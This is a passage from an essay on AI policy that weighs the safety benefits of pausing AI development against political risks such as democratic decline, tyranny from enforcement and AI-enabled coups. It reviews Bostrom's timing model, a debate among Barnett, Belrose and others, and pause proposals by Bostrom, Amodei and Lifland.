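| Initial chance of catastrophe | Danger falls 10% a year: Bostrom | With political risk added | Danger falls 50% a year: Bostrom | With political risk added |
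|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 6.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 11.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |

In the model, the added political risk shortens the best wait before launch by about half a year when safety research is fast and by up to two and a half years when it is slower. With slower research, the political risk also raises the acceptable chance of catastrophe at launch from 19% to 24%.

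But a yearly hazard describes democratic decline poorly because, unlike death, democratic breakdown is often reversed, at least as long as AI has not made the new rulers impossible to remove. The number to add is therefore the risk of decline minus the chance of recovery, which could be zero or negative. If each year of waiting made it 1% more likely that everyone would share the benefits, the best wait in the middle row would rise from 9.4 years to about 14.

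The model also leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom left for later work. To somebody who cares only about the very long run, ordinary deaths during the wait would barely matter. If the 1% political risk were the only harm from waiting, the best wait under the same formula would be about 17 years in the middle row, instead of 6.8. Political decline shortens the best wait in both cases, but leaving out future people makes the case for hurrying look stronger.

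In a more detailed version, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn fastest at that stage because they could test the actual system. *p* would have little time to change, but the few companies or officials who controlled the system would have sole access to it during the pause. Such exclusive access is one of the conditions that could make an AI-enabled coup possible, so a late pause would need outside supervision even if it were short.

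### Whether enforcement could lead to tyranny

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a global police state. He acknowledged that this conclusion was uncertain, and he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state.

Barnett argues that countries would have an incentive to cheat on a ban. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because each country can gain by setting lower taxes than the rest. He thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more, so a lasting ban would need something like a world government, and perhaps a war against countries that refused to join.

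Enforcement would also become harder every year. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. The second estimate comes from image recognition and is very uncertain. If both trends continued, the cost of training a system of a given ability would fall about 11-fold in two years and more than 100,000-fold in ten. Inspectors could begin by watching a few huge data centres, but they would eventually have to watch ordinary computers and the researchers who publish new methods.

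In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argues both that a worldwide pause is unlikely to happen and that it would do more harm than good if it did. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if an attempt at such a pause succeeded, and the risk of catastrophe from failing to align AI at 1–2%. Anyone who thinks misaligned AI is much more dangerous than she does could share her fear of tyranny and still support a pause.

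David Manheim, who favoured strong international rules, replied that Belrose's estimate did not specify the kind of enforcement, which could range from an ordinary treaty with inspections to a new global body with its own military powers. Belrose answered that she had allowed for an ordinary treaty, but thought a successful pause would very likely need a global government. Manheim pointed out that countries had mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating one. The world also phased out CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, although many industries depended on them.

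Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorships here. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't follow them, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. He doubted that voters would keep supporting a ban on AI once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers, let alone if it required their country to give up its sovereignty.

His reply is convincing about the most likely outcome, but a long ban could still do harm. If the treaty fails, AI development may continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate, which would also lower *p*. And his argument assumes that voters can stop an unpopular policy, and they are least able to do so in the countries where democracy has declined most.

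A later reply on the same forum described a more ordinary way for a technology to stall. In 1978, few people would have guessed that no new American nuclear power plant would be both started and finished until 2023. Increasingly expensive regulation caused this, while the rest of society carried on as before. If governments restricted AI in the same way, money and talent would move to other fields, which would slow the rapid progress that Barnett feared. This is a good answer for pauses of a few decades but is less reassuring for pauses of centuries. The comparison is also limited because software is much easier to copy and hide than a reactor.

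Under the cost formula, the kind of enforcement could matter more than anything that happens to democracy during the delay. On the plateau path, where waiting alone causes no loss, a 35% chance that enforcement led to tyranny would reduce *p* from 60% to 39%. The resulting loss would be 10.5 points, twice the loss from ten years of continued decline. A 1% chance would result in a loss of 0.3 points.

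### A short slowdown and an indefinite ban

Much of the case against pausing AI concerns bans with no end date. Barnett himself was undecided about brief pauses, but he worried that one might not stay brief. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. In 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. But scientists agreed to pause some genetic engineering research in 1974 and soon resumed it.

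Bostrom thinks the safest pause is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new government powers, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads last only a few months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks. A company can pause like this without any surveillance of the public, but only for as long as it is willing to let rivals gain on it.

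A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer and would carry more political risk. If it exempted the armed forces, the president could end up with the only advanced AI in the country. Bostrom thinks an international ban with effective inspections could avoid this problem by covering military projects too. However, such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. Its enforcement could also become totalitarian.

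A limited agreement would reduce these dangers. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The inspectors would have to visit a small number of large buildings, not search people's homes. If the agreement expired automatically, those who wanted to extend it would also have to secure its renewal.

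Amodei's proposal is milder still, because companies would keep training models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. AI companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with other countries. He also wants tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips. These measures would give governments some new powers over companies and trade but would not require surveillance of ordinary citizens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If so, a country whose institutions weakened during a slowdown would also make worse use of the extra time.

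Lifland's proposal falls between a short slowdown and an indefinite ban. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a long international slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks safety requires many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that, so his plan probably needs an international agreement and lasting enforcement. But the initial pause does not commit anyone to a permanent ban, and governments could test limited inspections before agreeing to anything more intrusive.
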